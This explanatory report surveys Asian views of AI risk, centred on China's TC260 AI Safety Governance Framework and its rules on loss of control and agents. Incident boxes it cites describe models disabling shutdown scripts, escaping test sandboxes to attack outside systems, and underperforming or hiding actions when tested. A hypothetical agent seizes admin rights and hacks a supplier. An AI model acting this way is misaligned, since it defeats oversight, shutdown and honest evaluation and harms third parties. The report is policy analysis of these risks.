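# How researchers and governments in Asia see the risks of AI, from present harms to human extinction

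## The range of AI risks and who speaks for Asia

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that AI systems cause now or might cause later. Officials and researchers in Asia discuss much the same risks as those in Europe and North America: fraud, deepfakes (fake but realistic images, video or sound), job losses, cyberattacks, new weapons, and systems that people can no longer stop. They often differ over what to call these risks, how to group them and which to deal with first.

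Asian countries also differ in how much AI they build and how they regulate it. China trains some of the strongest models in the world, while many of its neighbours import nearly all the AI they use. Melbourne Asia Review's *How governments in Asia juggle the pros and cons of AI* contrasts China, which wrote some of the earliest binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), with Japan, which has turned to a "light touch". The article also lists South Korea among the countries without an AI law, which is out of date. Simanjuntak (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, counts South Korea's AI Basic Act as one of only two binding AI regulations in effect anywhere. Her count is correct only if it excludes narrower rules such as China's.

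### Three levels of harm

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as fraud, bias, job loss or emotional dependence on a chatbot. One example is a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to get money from her father. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or severely harm very many people, whether or not humanity survives it. For example, a terrorist group could follow an AI model's instructions to make a pathogen and start an epidemic that kills millions, though societies eventually recover.

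Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe if they killed everyone, or if they ruled permanently over people who could not remove them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. She notes that another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, defined the term more broadly to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth.

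The evidence is weaker for the more severe harms. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. On biological weapons, it cites several developers who added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make such weapons. The evidence on systems that escape human control comes from laboratory experiments and theory.

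A risk can matter a great deal even when the evidence for it is thin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates an event's likelihood from its severity, arguing that an improbable event can be just as worrying if it is bad enough. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected harm. These different uses make it hard to compare one government's list of causes, such as insufficient testing, with another's list of disasters.

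Loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction in a way people cannot stop or correct, could lead to harm at any of these levels. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Documents that scientists agreed on in Asia define the term differently. As quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities, describes AI outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The statement from a 2025 meeting of scientists in Shanghai adds that such systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks", so a harmless escape would not count as loss of control under that definition.

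### Near or distant, small or extreme

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) show in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that sorting AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term" combines four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Many writers who use these labels treat near-term risks as small and long-term risks as extreme, but a pathogen that someone makes next month with a model already on sale would be both near-term and extreme.

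*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could slowly displace human decision-making. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, whose wages also create demand, and governments need people whose labour they can tax. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that do not. Wages will stop sustaining demand, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture and prevent a correction. This could all happen without an AI rebellion or any single step that looks like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and possibly unable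 even to sustain themselves, an outcome they class as existential.

The early steps need only present technology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to find tumours without AI fell by about 6% after some months of working with it. This effect is modest and does not show that the later steps would follow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and that in one of them nobody challenges the machines. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that economic pressure spills over into the politics and culture through which people would have to resist. This would make resistance difficult, but it hardly explains why resistance would fail everywhere.

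Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, so his usage fits this case badly. Kasirzadeh proposes a second, "accumulative" type of existential risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more cautious claim that today's harms may worsen other existential dangers, even if they are not existential themselves.

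### The quarrel over distraction

In Britain and the United States, these distinctions have divided people into opposing camps. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, places Joy Buolamwini, Kate Crawford and Safiya Noble on the side of present harms, and Bostrom, Elon Musk and the then prime minister Rishi Sunak on the side of existential risk. The first camp complains that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already hurts. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the same complaint, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their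 concern about immediate harms. One experiment found weak evidence that participants saw those harms as less serious, but the next did not reproduce it. The results suggest that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, at least in Britain and the United States. They leave open whether it distracts funders and regulators, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and this version of the complaint matters most in India.

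### Several Western agendas

The British government and the leading AI laboratories built their agenda around frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They rely on tests before release to find out what such a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will manage risk as its models improve. Most of this testing and risk management remains voluntary.

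The European Union approaches AI through product safety and fundamental rights. Its AI Act puts duties on those who sell or deploy AI in sensitive uses, much as EU law does for machinery or medical devices, and bans a few uses. EU policy also covers frontier AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, in which loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Shared terms can mislead. "Systemic risk" in the AI Act refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, but Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread deployment, such as changes in the labour market.

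The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments from AI developers to binding laws. For an Asian official, following "the West" on AI could therefore mean testing models for weapons knowledge, legislating against biased hiring software, or regulating very little.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments discussed these agendas together at a series of international summits, and Asian governments took part from the beginning. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. The signatories included China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.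 It does not mention extinction, and it calls bias, privacy and fairness critically important as well.

South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced two main texts. In the Australian government's copy of the leaders' declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the only Asian signatories are Japan, Singapore and South Korea. India, Indonesia and the Philippines joined those three in a longer ministerial statement, in which ministers undertook to identify thresholds for "severe risks" and gave two examples: a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported. However, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists China among the home countries and regions of the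 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul.

The Paris summit in February 2025, co-chaired by France and India, shifted the emphasis to inclusion and sustainability. Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union backed the joint statement, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. China and Singapore signed, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. China had earlier stayed out of a text about severe risks that Britain, which started the summit series, had joined. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

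### A shared scientific reference

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific account of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea, nominated members of its advisory panel. Two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers.

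The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the report does not commit any of their governments, so it would be wrong to cite it as the view of China or Indonesia.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. They report that some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so its judgement that "current systems" could not yet cause loss of control does not cover the models of 2026. Unlike the first edition, the new one leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on frontier AI. That makes this shared reference less useful to a ministry worried mainly about biased lending software.

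### What counts as evidence of a view

A leader's speech or signature shows what a government wants others to hear, but it is weak evidence of what officials believe. A state may decline to sign a text because of who drafted it or what else it contains, so China's refusal to sign in Seoul does not show that Beijing had stopped worrying about biological weapons in the six months since Bletchley.

Laws are better evidence of priorities because they show what a state is prepared to compel. But laws can go unenforced, and one may omit a danger because another already covers it. Technical standards give more detail about what engineers should check. However, company and agency specialists write many of them, compliance is often optional, and a long entry on a hazard may reflect one committee member's interests.

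Simanjuntak reports seven factors that recur when Asian governments define trust and safety: datasets, infrastructure, skills, supply chains, ethical development, accountability and institutional risk mitigation. Extinction is not on the list. Comparing policy documents in this way provides good evidence about official agendas, but no evidence that the same officials would privately call extinction impossible.

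Governments put staff and money into AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test models and study their risks. In Seoul, the leaders of Japan, Singapore and South Korea backed a network of these institutes. The existence of an institute reveals little by itself, because some only advise and cannot block a product's release. Scientists who sign public warnings usually mean them, but they choose to sign, so their views may not be typical of their field. Yao's opinion doesn't show what Chinese computer scientists in general think, let alone what the State Council, China's cabinet, will do.

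Only surveys record the views of people who have not chosen to speak publicly, and survey results depend heavily on the question. After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that asking what AI might be "capable of" could mix up likelihood with impact. When they asked about the two separately, respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equally serious. A poll that asks only whether people are "worried" cannot separate likelihood from impact, and translation into a dozen Asian languages adds noise.

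Limits on open dissent affect all of this material, though not equally. In China, Vietnam and Laos, a single party controls the press and can end the career of a scholar who attacks its policies. The Gulf monarchies also tolerate little criticism, while researchers in Japan or South Korea can denounce their government's AI plans in a newspaper without legal danger. If few authors in Chinese journals describe state surveillance as an AI risk, that doesn't show that Chinese researchers think it is harmless. Survey respondents may also give the safe answer. Some of what is published under censorship is still informative. A scholar who warns of a danger before officials have named it has taken some risk, so the warning deserves more weight than a repetition of the official line, which reveals little about what its author believes.

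Most of the literature deals with East, South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have written far less about how Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates see the risks, although both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement and nominated experts for the International AI Safety Report. No Central Asian state did any of these things, and there is too little evidence to make claims about Kazakhstan or its neighbours.

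## How China classifies AI risks

China has an official list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee called TC260 published in September 2024 and has revised each September since. It sorts risks by whether they come from flaws in the technology, the ways people use it, or its wider effects on society. The list is broader than most Western ones, partly because the Chinese word translated as "safety" in its title, "anquan", also means "security".

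### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attackers or threats to a state. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist, a hacker who steals a model and a foreign propaganda campaign are all *anquan* problems, so translators have to choose between the two English words each time.

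Translators render the Chinese word *anquan* inconsistently, sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". TC260's own English edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has "safety" in the title but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles. Jia (贾), Zhang (张) and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, use the same Chinese phrase as the framework's title, *anquan zhili*, but their English title has "security governance" instead of "safety governance". The full title of a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), contains *anquan* twice, and its translators wrote "cybersecurity" the first time and "safety" the second.

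The term *anquan* is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose and one that gives a politically forbidden answer, so TC260 could put on one list risks that a Western company would probably assign to separate departments. Version 1.0 includes wrong decisions by medical software, training data that an attacker has tampered with, generated content that threatens "ideological security", and "cognitive warfare", the use of fake news and bots to interfere in a country's internal affairs.

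Vocabulary alone cannot explain why the list puts ideology beside faulty diagnoses, since the German word *Sicherheit* also covers both safety and security. A better explanation is probably that TC260 is a cybersecurity committee working under an internet regulator that also polices online content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, observe that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules more than any other concern.

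### Who writes the framework, and who has to follow it

TC260 is short for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a body of the Standardization Administration of China. It works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0 of the framework, whose acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the contributors. The text therefore shows what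 a regulator, its technical bodies and some of the firms it regulates could agree on, but it is weaker evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders think.

The framework is not binding, so no company breaks the law merely by ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can still use it as a standard for judging companies. A Chinese-language newspaper in Canada reprinted the interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

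Parts of the framework also become formal standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for classifying and grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC updates the framework yearly to maintain its political influence, as it has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI.

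Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 writes the framework mainly for a domestic audience, though it also publishes it in English and may be trying partly to impress foreigners. The committee launches each version at a national cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations, and Chinese standards bodies then act on it. Diplomats also use the framework, whose classes of risk include "inherent" and "secondary" risks. The day after version 3.0 came out, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that Beijing takes AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, as reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

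### Three classes of risk

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, which includes models, algorithms, training data, and the hardware and software they run on. For example, a model may present falsehoods as facts, or its reasoning may be too opaque for anyone to trace an error to its source.

Application risks arise when people use AI, whether they make mistakes or intend harm. An official may paste confidential files into a chatbot and leak them. A fraudster may use a synthetic face to get past an identity check.

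Derivative risks are effects on society, culture and the environment that go beyond any single use. They include job losses, pressure on energy supplies and, at the extreme, the loss of human control over AI. The English contents page of version 3.0 uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the same Chinese word.

Version 1.0 had only inherent and application risks, with 13 entries in each class. Geopolitechs mistakenly says it had all three classes. Version 1.0 did cover the wider effects, but TC260 listed them as "ethical risks" under application risks. These effects were a growing gap between regions, upheaval in work and education, and a future AI that seizes power.

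Version 2.0 made derivative risks a separate class, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from the office of a European standards expert posted to China. The change makes sense because a user or provider could usually reduce an application risk by behaving better, but no single company causes a derivative risk such as a nationwide fall in the demand for labour. Version 2.0 also said more about open-weight models and weapons knowledge. It organised its safety advice by stage of a system's life, from development to daily use, whereas version 1.0 had addressed developers, service providers and users separately.

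The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the three classes but updates their contents. The application risks now have separate headings for AI agents and for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines whose movements AI controls. Someone could blind a robot's sensors, a surgical robot could injure a patient, or one faulty machine could stop an entire automated warehouse. According to Wen, computer networks used to carry information about the physical world into virtual space, and agents now also carry actions from virtual space into the physical world.

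The list of inherent risks has grown from 13 entries to 17. One new entry concerns synthetic data, which is training data produced by another AI. Models that learn from too much of it can lose information about rare cases and repeat old errors until their performance declines. Version 3.0 also has boxes describing reported incidents, including one in which a model disabled the script meant to shut it down.

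Not all Chinese researchers accept this scheme. Jia and colleagues complain that existing classifications of language-model risks are fragmented. They propose only two classes, inherent and application, because they say a risk arises from a model's internal complexity together with its interactions with the outside world. Their proposal resembles version 1.0. It works well enough for a single product but has no obvious place for harms that build up across a whole economy.

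### Five levels of severity

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and a regulator could not tell from a list alone where to begin. In version 1.0, TC260 had only recommended that authorities sort AI systems into grades and register those above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. In version 2.0, it graded the risks themselves by three criteria.

The application scenario is the setting in which people use the system, so an error in a hospital is more serious than an error in a film recommendation. The level of intelligence is how much the system can do by itself. A program that drafts an email for someone to check would rank below an agent that sends it. The scale of application is how widely people use the system. A fault in software used by one firm may set that firm back a day, but the same fault in an assistant on every phone could affect a country.

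SESEC lists the five risk levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 repeats the three criteria in its opening principles and has a three-page appendix on grading. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five levels, with detailed rules for each sector, but it wrongly presents the levels as new.

All three criteria are practical because an official can assess them before anything goes wrong, but none measures how likely an accident is. A very reliable system and a badly tested one could therefore receive the same grade if they do the same job for the same number of people. Regulators would need test results to tell them apart. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology centre that helped draft version 3.0, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source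 components and the strength of models' safeguards. The national radio network reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026).

Sheehan and Singer call the grading scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and much depends on how each sector's regulators adapt it. Wen describes the intended result as a moving balance in which the required precautions rise and fall with the risk. This fits the framework's priorities, since versions 1.0 and 3.0 both put AI development first.

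### An agent that breaks into another company

Suppose a furniture maker tells an AI agent to find cheaper freight. The agent comes across a password in the company's files and uses it to give itself administrator rights. Then, although nobody told it to attack anyone, it exploits a software flaw to break into a haulier's server and reads the confidential price list.

This incident matches one of the inherent risks in version 3.0, which covers models that behave in ways people don't expect. TC260 describes a model that acquires permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish its task. The incident also matches two application risks. One is the abuse of identities and permissions, since the furniture maker left a powerful password within the agent's reach. The other is the autonomous cyberattack, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack and carries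 it out. The incident would involve derivative risks only if its effects spread through society or people could no longer stop the agent.

This one break-in therefore falls under three entries in two classes, so a count of incidents by class would include it twice. The overlap is still useful for prevention because the entries identify different people who could have acted. The developer could have trained the model to stay within its limits, and the furniture maker could have stored the password securely. OhmyNews compares version 3.0's appendix on agents to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves risky operations, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when retiring it. If the agent had needed a person's approval before changing its own rights, the break-in would probably have failed early.

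The same event would have fitted badly into version 1.0. Its entry on cyberattacks covered people who use AI as a weapon, and its entry on uncontrollable AI covered a future system that tries to take power from humans. An ordinary office agent that breaks the rules to do its job fits neither entry well. TC260 had practical reasons to fill this gap. A box in version 3.0 cites industry reports of a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its test score. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September 2026 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance against such attacks, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

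The furniture maker's agent is harder to grade. It would rank high on intelligence, because it plans and acts without supervision, but low on scale, because only one firm uses it. Buying freight is also not a sensitive activity. A middle grade such as "considerable" seems plausible. The grade should rise if a hospital ran the same agent or a phone maker installed it on millions of devices.

A Chinese government policy on AI agents from May 2026 sets different rules for sectors depending on their risk. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety face mandatory standards, filing with the authorities and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves.

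One weakness of this approach is that an agent can do damage outside the setting where its owner uses it. The furniture maker's agent could just as easily have broken into a hospital, and the low sensitivity of freight purchasing would still have lowered its grade. OhmyNews makes a similar objection to South Korea's AI law, which concentrates on ten high-impact fields such as energy, medicine and hiring. China's rules for agents do deal with conduct, but the setting is still one of the three criteria that decide how strict those rules should be, so OhmyNews goes too far when it praises China for regulating what AI does instead of where people use it.

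### When a foreign export ban counts as a flaw in AI

One of the inherent risks is political rather than technical. TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, so that chips, software, tools or services may stop arriving. TC260 names no country, but the United States is the obvious target, since it restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in version 3.0, but version 1.0 had almost the same entry in 2024, except that it did not mention services.

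One can reasonably argue that supply is a matter of *anquan*. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans needs replacement chips and software updates. If a foreign supplier cuts these off, known defects stay unrepaired and the system may eventually fail, which would harm patients whatever the cause. Computer security specialists have long regarded keeping a system available as part of their job. The list reflects this thinking by placing the supply entry under computing facilities and operating environment, after the entries on faulty chips and insecure software components.

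Supply chain risk still fits poorly with TC260's definition of inherent risks, which come from technical defects or weaknesses that AI cannot entirely avoid. An export ban is a foreign government's decision, and lifting it would remove the risk without any change to a model or a chip. The remedies in version 1.0 have the same problem. Beyond a general instruction to consider the security of the supply chain, TC260 advises developers to track and repair flaws in hardware and software, which does not help when a ban cuts off their supply.

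Chinese regulators have grouped these risks differently. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, the May 2026 policy on agents divides risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived ones. The commentary's examples of supply-chain risk involve tampered software, not export bans.

The entry makes most sense if *anquan* includes the security of China's AI industry as well as people's safety from AI. The harm it describes is an obstacle to development, which supports this reading. The entry is also political, because it objects to export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. TC260 does not seem to object to export controls in general, since version 1.0 tells Chinese developers to obey them when supplying models abroad. OhmyNews finds a related concern in version 3.0's appendix on trustworthy AI, which includes respect for national sovereignty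 and a right not to be forced to take sides.

The first entries in version 3.0 concern false output, weak safeguards and models that disobey, all of which would be familiar to American safety researchers. The Chinese list differs in the risks it adds to these. OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from humans, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society.

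Western lists of risks from frontier AI are much shorter. The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) sets thresholds for two kinds of danger, people misusing a model and a model deceiving its developers about its aims. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, also covers only potential catastrophic risks from developing and releasing advanced models. These lists are based on what a powerful model might do, so they leave out risks such as a developer being unable to buy chips.

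The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a company needs to consider only its own models, while TC260 writes for a whole economy. The International AI Safety Report is a closer match. Its "malfunctions" category corresponds roughly to China's inherent risks, "malicious use" to application risks, and "systemic risks" to derivative risks. A supply cut-off would fit best among the report's systemic risks, since it is not a model malfunction.

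The two approaches can lead to opposite judgements of the same policy. Someone who worries mainly about what the most powerful models could do may see a chip shortage as a safeguard, because it slows the training of such models. TC260 lists the shortage itself as a risk, so a negotiator who proposed tighter chip controls for the sake of AI safety would be proposing to increase something China already counts as a danger.

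## Loss of human control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials use the word *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control", for two different events. In the first, an AI agent breaks rules or exceeds its permissions while doing a job, and its operator can usually still stop it. The furniture maker's agent that broke into a haulier's server is an example. In the second, AI competes with humanity for control, and people may never get it back. China has begun to write enforceable rules about the first kind of event, but the second appears mainly in guidance and speeches.

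### An unsettled definition

The legal scholar Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI, so he proposed his own in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. He considers an AI system out of control if it does not work towards the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. This definition is very wide because either condition is enough. It would include a translation program that keeps garbling contracts, even though anyone can switch it off.

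Li also lists a use of *shikong* (loss of control) that has little to do with AI disobeying people. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework refers to losing control over weapons knowledge, meaning that extremists could use an obedient model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A Chinese text that calls for preventing *shikong* may therefore be about terrorism.

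Li suggests making the idea of control more precise by borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's operations as well as paying for or equipping it. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular acts. The furniture maker arguably had overall control of its agent, because it equipped the agent and gave it a task, but it did not have effective control over the break-in, which nobody ordered. Under the effective control test, much of what agents do on their own initiative is already outside human control.

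### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

In its September 2024 framework, TC260 wrote for the first time that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording from that point. Geopolitechs likens the framework at that stage to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

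In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added that a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence might come first and lead AI to gather resources and copy itself. Such a leap would leave regulators little time to react to early signs.

Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trustworthy application" and preventing loss of control. Tsinghua CISS quote TC260 as wanting to prevent risks that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity". An expert commentary on the website of the CAC, the internet regulator, linked this principle to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The framework is voluntary. In the English text in Li's glossary, developers "will be required" to test their models regularly for this risk, but the Chinese sentence has no word for "required".

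In the preface to Version 3.0, from September 2026, TC260 writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself. In 2025 it had described the "leap" only as a possibility. According to the preface, models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The preface includes no measurements of this trend. TC260 calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the process will exceed what people can foresee and control.

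TC260 now lists deceiving evaluators, hiding capabilities and refusing users' instructions among the technical flaws of current models. Besides the model that disabled its shutdown script, a box in the text cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid. The doubt about tests is a particular problem for China, which relies heavily on them, because a model could pass by behaving well only while it is being tested.

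TC260 also keeps escape from human control among the possible wider effects of AI on society, so version 3.0 covers the danger twice. The 2024 version described acquiring outside resources as something a self-aware AI might do one day. The 2026 version also treats it as a defect that ordinary models can have without self-awareness. This makes the risk easier to regulate, because officials who don't believe machines can become conscious can still require a working shutdown switch. However, the industry reports concern individual models, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

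The principle on loss of control has also changed, from a 2025 text about threats to human survival to a 2026 text that begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Human survival now appears in a different principle, next to citizens' rights and national security. Both versions require that AI always remain under human control, but the emphasis has moved towards the smaller and more immediate kind of *shikong* (loss of control).

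### Xi Jinping's four questions

China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the subject far more prominence in July 2026 in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked the international community how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance could adapt to the ethical challenges of technology, and how everyone could benefit from AI while the divide between countries widens. The first two questions bear on control, but neither is about whether anyone should build machines that people might fail to control.

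In the second of his four recommendations, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also said that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that opposes building superintelligence, interprets this as a warning that AI could escape human control. That reading is fair, but MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI, and Xi did not say which kind of loss of control he meant. He called AI a "trusted tool" and spent much of the speech on economic growth and help for developing countries, including 5,000 places on training programmes.

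The speech soon influenced official texts. The principle on loss of control in version 3.0 repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and the preface mentions his four questions. Officials who want stricter rules can therefore quote a phrase that few colleagues will dispute.

Eight months earlier, mostly experts had been discussing the topic. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises, an expert programme proposed international emergency procedures that included halting risky experiments. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

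### Rules for AI agents

The most concrete Chinese measures deal with AI agents. The CAC issued the policy of 8 May 2026 with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and vulnerable systems. Developers have to improve how they detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. They should also tell users about the decisions an agent makes on its own and leave the final decision to them. A legal commentary on Mondaq classifies the text as a policy document, so regulators will need standards or further rules to enforce much of it.

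In July the Standardization Administration approved a plan for one such standard, the mandatory national "Basic Safety Requirements for AI Agent Applications", under the number 20263116-Q-252. The state news agency's website, 新华网, reported the approval in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The CAC oversees the work, and the lead drafters are the state-owned operator China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. The drafters intend to turn general safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use to decide which products may enter the market. According to the report, the reason for acting now is that the danger has spread from the text and images AI systems produce to the actions they take.

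The planned standard concentrates on products and services for the public. It would cover an assistant on a phone, but perhaps not a model that a developer is still testing or uses only in its own offices. Unless the drafters widen its scope, it could miss failures that happen before a product goes on sale. The CAC official Wang Lihong warned of such failures on 1 September. She described frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get round safety limits and attack real systems outside, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Only weeks earlier, researchers had reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had bypassed a British government sandbox.

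On 4 November 2026, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, signed a voluntary pact with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations (Zaobao, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026). The 20 signatories promised to monitor their AI agents and build in circuit-breakers that stop abnormal activity, to prevent leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over the agents' behaviour.

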